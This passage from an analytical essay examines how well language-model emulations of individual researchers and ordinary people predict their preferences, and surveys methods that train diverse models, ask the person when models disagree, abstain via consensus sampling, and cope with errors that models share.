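| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.11% | 61.96% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.49% | 52.97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.44% | 45.81% |

PhD 1's own ratings predict her preferences best, with accuracy 26.6 points above guessing, but PhD 2's ratings do almost as well, at 24.7 points above. PhD 2's ratings therefore give about 93 per cent of the improvement that PhD 1's own ratings give. For PhD 2's preferences, the corresponding share from somebody else's ratings is about 82 per cent.

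The remaining 1.9 points for PhD 1 may not be real. Gu, Lin and colleagues give margins of error of roughly three points for similar comparisons between the language-model raters. They also chose which version of each reward model to keep by checking the versions against that model's own rater's preferences on the same 80 requests, which gives the matching model a small advantage.

One explanation is that the two researchers have very similar tastes. Another is that their tastes differ a good deal and the reward models have learned mainly what they share. Counting how often the two researchers rank a pair of ideas in the same order would help to decide, since frequent disagreement would mean that the reward models had failed to capture their individual tastes.

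The language-model raters are much worse substitutes. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings predicted PhD 2 worse than guessing would. So a person-model may do worse if it fills gaps with a typical AI assistant's judgement than with a human colleague's.

Gu, Lin and colleagues then trained a small language model for each rater to generate ideas that the rater's reward model scored highly. PhD 1 preferred her generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 comparisons, and PhD 2 did so in 17 of 30. Neither result is strong evidence, since a fair coin flipped 30 times would land heads at least 19 times about 10% of the time. Beating GPT-4.1 also doesn't show that a generator suits one person in particular, because the generator may produce better ideas in general.

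A better test has each rater compare the generator built for them with one built for someone else. Gu, Lin and colleagues did this only for the three language-model raters. Each preferred its own generator to both of the others, which won between 3.3 and 36.7 per cent of the time. They didn't ask PhD 1 to choose between her generator and PhD 2's, so we don't know how much those two differ.

The results for Gemini and Claude Haiku suggest that generators trained for different raters could differ more than the reward models do. The reward model trained on Gemini's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences correctly 90.7 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for the one trained on Haiku's own ratings. The gap was even smaller for Gemini's preferences. Yet Gemini and Haiku each preferred the generator trained for them in 19 of 30 comparisons. One generator being better overall can't explain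 this, because both raters would then have preferred it.

With so few comparisons this could still be luck, but there is a plausible mechanism. Training pushes a generator towards whatever its reward model scores highest, and those ideas may be unlike any the rater has seen. Two reward models that give ordinary ideas similar scores can score extreme ones differently, and training then turns a small difference in predictions into a larger difference in what the generators write. Using a person-model to search for the research plan its subject would most approve of would carry the same risk.

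None of this tests unfamiliar problems, because the test requests were a random selection from the same pool of 400 as the training requests and so resemble them. But the pool covers ten broad areas, from trustworthy AI to the humanities and law. Without collecting any new ratings, someone could train a reward model on most of these areas and test it on one left out of training. That would roughly show how well a researcher's taste in one field predicts her taste in another.

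### How well experts predict each other

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would be right on 77 per cent.

When the prompt included examples of researchers' earlier preferences, some models improved and others didn't. The explanations the models wrote with their predictions often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher tends to like. This resembles the borrowing of techniques in the 217-researcher test. A rule such as "she likes interpretability" may predict a researcher's choices well among proposals like those in the examples, but it doesn't help when neither proposal uses a technique she has already judged.

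The 77 per cent figure applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for clear preferences. When the researchers first rated proposals on their own, their preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions that followed and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal.

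A model of one researcher should reproduce her expectations and the weight she gives to novelty, but few people would want it to reproduce her misreadings. A single rating reflects all three. Baig and colleagues let their researchers revise their scores after talking to a colleague. This should remove some of the misreadings, but it may also remove some real differences, since people can defer to a confident colleague.

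### Digital twins of ordinary people

There are far more tests on people who aren't researchers. In this literature, a *digital twin* is a language model that is given information about a real person in its prompt and answers questions as that person.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, typically about 870 words per person. The models filled in a personality questionnaire as each person, and the researchers compared the results with that person's real scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models also filled in the questionnaire without any posts.

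Most people in the sample were very open to new experience, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that rates everybody as open will do well on average. GPT-4's openness ratings were off by 0.50 on average with the posts and 0.58 without them, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large survey. GPT-4 may have beaten the random scores without learning much about these people, since two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, were off by only 0.47 when they saw no posts. GPT-4 was also more accurate for people who really were open. It was off by about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the sample and by about 1.1 for the least open quarter.

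Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used far more information about each person, from a public data set of 2,058 Americans who answered several waves of survey questions. They created each digital twin by putting one person's record in a prompt. Across 17 tasks, the twins were 68 to 72 per cent accurate, depending on the model. But for most individual questions, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own answers was below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks it was no better than a random baseline.

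These two results are compatible. If 70 of 100 people would accept an offer, a set of twins that all accept it is right 70 per cent of the time but doesn't show which 30 people would refuse. An emulation of a researcher could likewise have a good overall record by giving the answers most of her colleagues would give, and still be wrong on the questions where she disagrees with them.

The twins also made fewer of the mistakes that people make. In one task, the best strategy is always to bet on the more likely outcome. Only 30 per cent of people did so, but all the models did. In another, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but with five of the six models, at most 9.4 per cent of the twins refused it. Zhang and Ma suggest that training language models to give helpful and correct answers may suppress intuitive human ones. One model, DeepSeek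 V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 human biases they tested, while the others reproduced between 5 and 7.

A builder therefore may not be able to choose between the forgetful adder's 115 and the 125 that the adder would endorse, because the underlying language model may correct the adder's mistake without instructions to do so. It may also correct an unusual view that she holds for good reasons.

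Zhang and Ma also varied what the prompt contained. Their predictions of personality answers were nearly as good when they used only the parts of a person's record closely related to the trait as when they used the full record. Predictions from demographic facts alone were worse. The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount.

### Missing information or a poor reader

A model of a person can give a wrong answer for two reasons. The corpus may lack the necessary information, in which case the builder needs other records of the person. The model may also have failed to extract information that is there, and then a better model or prompt would help. Most of these studies report scores that fit both explanations.

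Even a perfect reader of a poor corpus would pull estimates towards the average. Suppose the signs of extraversion in people's posts have a correlation of 0.3 with their real extraversion. Someone two standard deviations more extraverted than average will, on average, write posts that look 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. A reader who knows how unreliable posts are will multiply by 0.3 again and estimate her extraversion at 0.18 standard deviations above average. So Zhang and Ma's finding that twins overestimate people with low scores and underestimate people with high ones doesn't by itself show that the models read badly.

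A score that falls when the model gets more information is easier to interpret. A good reader can ignore useless material, so accurate information about a person shouldn't make predictions worse on average. Di Cursi and colleagues found that posts sometimes increased the error, and Gu and colleagues found that 18 of 19 models produced output less similar to a researcher's next paper when given her earlier ones. GPT-5.1's fall in similarity of 0.02 is negligible, but the consistent pattern suggests that the models used the papers badly. It doesn't show that the papers contained enough for a better reader to predict the next one well.

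Builders can use several tests to tell the two causes apart, one of which is to state the missing information in the prompt. Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each person's real personality scores in place of the posts, and GPT-4 turned these into consistent questionnaire answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. For those traits at least, its trouble with the posts doesn't come from an inability to express a personality it has been given. The answer key in the 217-researcher test can be used in the same way. Given the real motivation and core idea, GPT-5.1 reached a similarity of only 3.99, compared with 3.64 with no history. A perfect understanding of the researcher's intentions might therefore have raised its score by only about 0.35 points, and the test can't easily detect a partial understanding.

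Another test is to keep the corpus the same and change how the model uses it. Gu and colleagues tried a longer procedure on Qwen-3, which drafted a proposal, searched the researcher's earlier papers for what was missing, and rewrote the draft to match a profile of her habits. Similarity to the real paper rose to 3.64, from 3.33 with two earlier papers in the prompt and 3.41 with none. This suggests that the earlier papers contained something useful that the model didn't pick up from the simpler prompt, though rewriting a proposal several times might improve it whoever the author is. Running the same procedure with another researcher's papers and profile would show how much of the gain depends on using the right person's.

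Human experts can be the alternative reader. A tester could give them a researcher's earlier papers and four proposals on her new topic, one hers and three by others in her field, and ask them to pick hers. Someone would first have to rewrite all four in neutral language, as Gu, Lin and colleagues did with generated ideas, so that the experts couldn't recognise her by her phrasing. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. If the experts were right half the time and the model a quarter, the papers would contain information that helps identify her proposal, and the model would have missed it. If the experts also did no better than guessing, the information would more likely be absent, though a more capable reader might still find it.

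A tester can be sure that the information is missing only by controlling what goes into the corpus. For the invented researcher with forty experimental papers, the tester would write the papers first and only then decide whether the researcher trusts experiments everywhere or only where failure can be repeated. The papers then can't contain any trace of the decision. If a model given these papers assigns a 95 per cent probability to her running the unrepeatable trial, its confidence must come from somewhere else, such as the kinds of scientist described in its pretraining data.

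The tester could then add one paper in which she turns down a cheap experiment because nobody could undo a failure. If the model's answer about the unrepeatable trial doesn't change, the model has failed to use evidence it was given. Repeating this with a plainer or subtler clue would show how explicit a researcher has to be before a model uses the clue. The results might not carry over exactly to real papers, where clues are mixed with co-authors' opinions and reviewers' demands, but they would show whether a builder should next improve how the model uses her papers or try to find her notebooks.

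## Methods that use disagreement between models

If a builder can't tell which of several fitting models is right, they can keep them all and look for problems on which the models give different answers. Retraining with new random seeds doesn't reliably produce models that disagree, since all the runs may learn the same shortcut, as the hundred BERT runs did with passive sentences. In 2022, two groups published methods that push models to differ during training. They used small networks, mostly to classify images, and later work has found problems with the approach, but the idea applies fairly directly to models of a person.

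### Training models to differ

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) train several networks at once on the same labelled images. Each network has to get the labels right, and the training penalizes pairs of networks that rely on the same features. They measure what a network relies on by calculating how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The penalty makes these sensitivities differ between networks, until the change that most affects one network's answer has almost no effect on another's.

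With this penalty alone, the networks differed in trivial ways, each relying on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps each network sensitive to the ways real images vary, which they estimate from unlabelled examples. They then remove both penalties and train each network a little more on the parts of the image it uses most. Models of a researcher could differ just as trivially, since one might respond to her semicolons and another to her commas while both agree on every problem that matters.

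The main experiment used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training images, all four pictures indicated the right label, so a network could use any of them. In each of four tests, only one picture indicated the label and the others were random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

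| Picture that indicates the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight diverse networks | Training on the test's own kind of image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digit | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| House number | 50.0 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Clothing | about 50 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Vehicle | 50.0 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

Networks trained the ordinary way learned to use only the digit, while the eight networks between them learned to use all four pictures. But the middle column reports whichever of the eight did best on each test, and picking that network requires knowing the test answers. The same is true of the result on tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, where accuracy rose from 68.4 per cent with ordinary training to 82.5 per cent with the full method. The network that did best on images from one new hospital was typically not the best on images from another. Teney and colleagues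 argue that the choice has to rely on information from outside the training data, such as a few labelled examples of the new kind or an expert's inspection of what each network uses.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, include that choice in the method:

1. Build one network with a shared body and two or more output layers, called heads, and train every head to label the training images correctly.
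2. Show the heads unlabelled images of the new kind, and penalise them when one head's answers help to predict another's.
3. Add a smaller penalty to stop any head from giving the same answer to everything.
4. Rank the new images by how far apart the heads' answers are, have a person label the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

In their illustration, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds, and you can choose between them using a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert. Step 2 requires unrelated answers rather than opposite ones because a head that always contradicted the animal head would also be basing its answers on the animal.

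Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which, during training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, their method was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary pair of separately trained networks. Applying step 4 to the ordinary pair raised its score only to 36.0 per cent. A few answers from a person therefore help little if the models she is choosing between have all learned the same thing.

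For a person-model, a list of new problems without the researcher's answers would take the place of the unlabelled images. Somebody has to write that list, and their choice of problems affects which rules give different answers. If every problem is costly to test and allows only one failure, a head that follows H2 (she uses the cheapest convincing method) and one that follows H3 (she experiments only where failure can be repeated) will agree on the whole list, and training won't separate them.

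Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that this dependence is strong. They compared Lee and colleagues' method with a similar one that trains each new model to contradict the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the misleading feature pointed to the right label in about half of the unlabelled images, and the other method worked best when it always pointed to the wrong one. With other mixes of images, accuracy was up to 30 points lower. Using the second-best pretrained network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. In one experiment, changing only the unlabelled images lowered a simple network's accuracy from 89.2 to 55.4 per cent and raised a more elaborate one's from 56.7 to 77.0.

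Training more than two models didn't help either. Benoit and colleagues prove that models can differ greatly from each other without any of them being good. For eight new yes-or-no problems, for example, there are 15 sets of answers such that any two agree on at most half of the problems, and none is right on more than half. If two models often suffice in practice, it is because the network's inductive bias already favours something close to the right rule. The method therefore still depends on a prior, which enters through the choice of network and the list of unlabelled problems.

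Newer methods change where the disagreement comes from. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) needs no unlabelled data and trains models to disagree on the training examples they find hard. In a researcher's corpus, those might be the papers that show her unusual rules, or the ones where a co-author picked the method. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to label clear images correctly and to differ on blurred ones, so that disagreement can flag unfamiliar inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses a related method to spot outliers. An emulation would benefit from a warning that a problem is unfamiliar, but the corpus may still settle the answer to an unfamiliar problem. For example, H1, H2 and H3 all predict that she would run an experiment in a field she has never touched, if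 trials there are cheap and repeatable.

### Choosing what to ask her

Suppose the researcher is willing to answer one question. Reader A gives probabilities of 0.6 to H1 (she trusts experiment over argument), 0.3 to H2 and 0.1 to H3. Each rule predicts a definite answer, so the expected information in her reply equals the reader's uncertainty about it beforehand. If she argues with probability p, that is

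−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

On a problem where experiments are costly and failure is repeatable, only H2 predicts an argument, so p is 0.3 and the answer gives an expected 0.52 + 0.36 = 0.88 bits. The last column of the table shows how much of the information in each reply bears on the problem the emulation has to decide, where experiments are costly and failure can happen only once.

| Question | Rules that predict "argue" | Probability of "argue" | Bits about her rule | Bits about the new problem |
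| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap, repeatable | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap, one-time | H3 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Costly, repeatable | H2 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Costly, one-time (the new problem) | H2 and H3 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Asking about the new problem is best, and if that isn't possible, the costly, repeatable case is the better substitute. Lee and colleagues' ranking wouldn't show this, because it gives every head the same weight and in each of the last three rows one head differs from the other two. The result also depends on the reader. Reader B, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for H1, H2 and H3, would get 0.97 bits about her rule from either the cheap, one-time case or the costly, repeatable one, but only 0.72 from the new problem, where H2 and H3 both predict an argument.

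A question can yield many bits without being able to change the decision. Suppose, as before, that the emulation should run an irreversible trial only if it is about 99 per cent sure that she would. If she answers "experiment" to the costly and repeatable case, that rules out H2, but H1 is still only 86 per cent probable, so the emulation should argue. It should also argue if she answers "argue". The question with 0.88 bits therefore can't change the decision on its own, and neither can the one with 0.47. Asking both could change it, but only if she answered "experiment" each time, which Reader A expects with probability 0.6.

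This assumes that she answers as she would act. If one answer in ten is wrong, the costly and repeatable question provides 0.46 bits of information instead of 0.88.

### An imitator that asks when its models differ

The emulation could also decide when to ask the person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that starts with a set of models of a person and a prior over them, and updates by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts. At each step it considers only the most probable models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives that action, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to act instead.

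| | Experiment | Argue | Ask her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.05 | |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.95 | |
| Imitator | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

An imitator that averaged the two models with equal weight would experiment half the time, although one model predicts that she hardly ever would. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each action prevents this. It also separates doubt about her rule from variation in her behaviour. If both models assigned a 60 per cent probability to experimenting and 40 per cent to arguing, the imitator would act at those rates and never ask.

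A model counts as leading if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. For example, under Reader A's probabilities, only H3 predicts an argument on the cheap problem that can fail only once. With α at 0.2, H3 is excluded because its probability, 0.1, is less than 0.2 × 1, and the imitator runs the experiment without asking. With α at 0.05, H3 is included, so the lowest probability among the leading models is zero for both actions and the imitator always asks.

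Cohen and colleagues prove three things that matter here:

- The true model stays among the leading ones for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior. If w is 0.1 and α is 0.001, that is 99 per cent.
- The imitator asks less and less often, although it may never stop completely.
- If the true model does stay among the leading ones, events that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. The bound on their probability shrinks much more slowly than the original probability, however.

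These methods don't assume that the new problems resemble the old ones, or that the imitator can start again after a mistake. Only the person's own actions count as evidence, so the imitator can't become more confident in a rule by following it repeatedly. The guarantee is similar to that of Solomonoff's predictor, except that the imitator arranges its own corrections before acting.

The bound on questions is very weak. With two actions and the values of w and α above, it would allow the imitator to ask at every step for 500 billion steps. Cohen and colleagues call this kind of dependence on the prior a weakness. In their simulation, the imitator asked far less often. It used about half a million possible models to imitate a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times, which by my calculation is about 4 per cent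 of the occasions when a client needed a restaurant, and no client left.

The guarantees hold only if the true model is in the set, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic for a real person. The method also requires a person who can answer. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, recommend a similar method for hospitals, where a doctor is available. They trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Almost all the networks in a group had statistically indistinguishable accuracy, yet the share of images on which some of them disagreed ranged from 1.2 to 50 per cent, depending on the task and the type of network. Passing those images to an expert made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable.

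### When nobody can ask her

If the researcher can't be asked, because they are dead or too busy, the simplest alternative is to give no answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that can abstain in this way, using several models, some of which may be unsafe. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and calculates the probability that each model gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it abstains.

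With models A and B and s set to 1, "experiment" and "argue" each have a lowest probability of 0.05 and an average of 0.5, so the algorithm accepts whichever it draws with probability 0.1. With one round it abstains 90 per cent of the time, as often as the other imitator would ask. With ten rounds it abstains 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of the time, and otherwise picks between the two answers at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that with R rounds the chance of a bad answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, so adding rounds produces more answers but weakens the guarantee.

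They warn that even harmless models may overlap very little. Two good models of the researcher would hardly ever assign similar probabilities to the same page of prose, so the method would work better on her decisions than on her sentences.

The other substitute is to find a record in which she has already answered, using the table of questions as a guide. A list of projects she abandoned, with her reasons, comes closest to the cases that can fail only once. A draft may show an argument that she later replaced with an experiment, and why she replaced it. For the costly and repeatable case, referee reports are weaker evidence against H2 than a costly experiment of her own would be. Referees often demand expensive experiments but don't pay for them, so someone who follows H2 in her own work might ask others for trials that she would never run herself.

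A builder can check whether such records help by adding them to a test that uses researchers who changed topic. One model would get only a researcher's earlier papers, another would also get her referee reports, and a third would get the papers with a colleague's reports instead of hers.

### Choosing the extrapolation on purpose

A builder with no answer and no record can still choose a rule deliberately. Lee and colleagues did this with images that paired a digit with a vehicle, where both always indicated the same label in training. A visualisation showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. They knew the label was supposed to refer to the vehicle, so they could choose the right head from a single training image, without labelling any new ones.

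Other methods act earlier. Teney and colleagues' method can train a final network on only the features that someone has selected. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fixes in advance which concepts a language model has and how to trace its outputs to them, which narrows the range of models that training can produce. A builder might use this to ensure that a person-model has a concept of irreversible failure, which it needs to represent H3. *CoinRun* (2023) claims that a proprietary algorithm can safely extend an agent's concepts to new environments, partly by training diverse models, but the claim comes from the algorithm's developers and needs independent testing.

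One objection is that the builder's judgement then replaces the author's. Lee and colleagues knew what their labels meant because they made the data set. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the researcher, and a builder who removes H1 because unrepeatable trials seem reckless makes the same substitution as Dworkin's judge.

I think the objection is right about some features but not others. Removing a journal's house style as a predictor of her experiments imposes no view about how research should be done, because nobody supposes that house style was her reason for choosing them. But cost, repeatability or the wish to satisfy reviewers could each have been her reason, so a builder who removes one of these is answering the question that the emulation was meant to answer. There may be good grounds for doing so, such as safety, but users should then know that the builder supplied the answer.

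### When every model makes the same mistake

Every method that relies on disagreement gives no warning when the models all make the same mistake. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every network in a group misdiagnosed, and a rule that sends only disputed cases to a doctor would miss them.

Building person-models on language models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such language models often make the same mistakes. On one benchmark, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. That pair was extreme, but more accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, so waiting for better models may not help.

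*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports a similar gap in a task where an agent completes jobs. Five policies behaved identically with five jobs but differently with six or more. Some combination of their actions still succeeded every time, but a majority vote did worse. A program could check which actions worked in that task, but there is no such check for what an absent researcher would do.

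Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that the models gave most of their shared wrong answers consistently. The study was small and exploratory, and some of the questions may be faulty.

These tests had multiple-choice answers, and none concerned a particular person. With only two options, "experiment" and "argue", two models that are both wrong must agree, so the value of their agreement as evidence depends on how often they are wrong about the same problems. Suppose two models of a person are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, so when they agree they are right 94 per cent of the time. If they always err together, they always agree, and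 they are still right only 80 per cent of the time.

A builder can estimate which situation applies by testing the models on topics where the researcher's answers are known. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable measure. Two models each answer the same question several times, and their answers are paired. Among pairs with at least one wrong answer, the measure is the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. A low share on those topics would be reassuring, though the models might still share a mistake about problems where failure can happen only once.

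The asking imitator has the same weakness. If its set contains H1 and H2 but not H3, both models predict an experiment on the cheap problem that can fail only once, so it runs the experiment without asking. The builder can add H3 by hand, and probably should, but there is always another exception to add. An imitator that gives equal weight to all eight rules that fit her papers on five kinds of problem will, with a small enough α, ask about each of the other three kinds when it first meets them. That is safe while she is there to answer, but without her the emulation has no answer for the problems it was built to handle.
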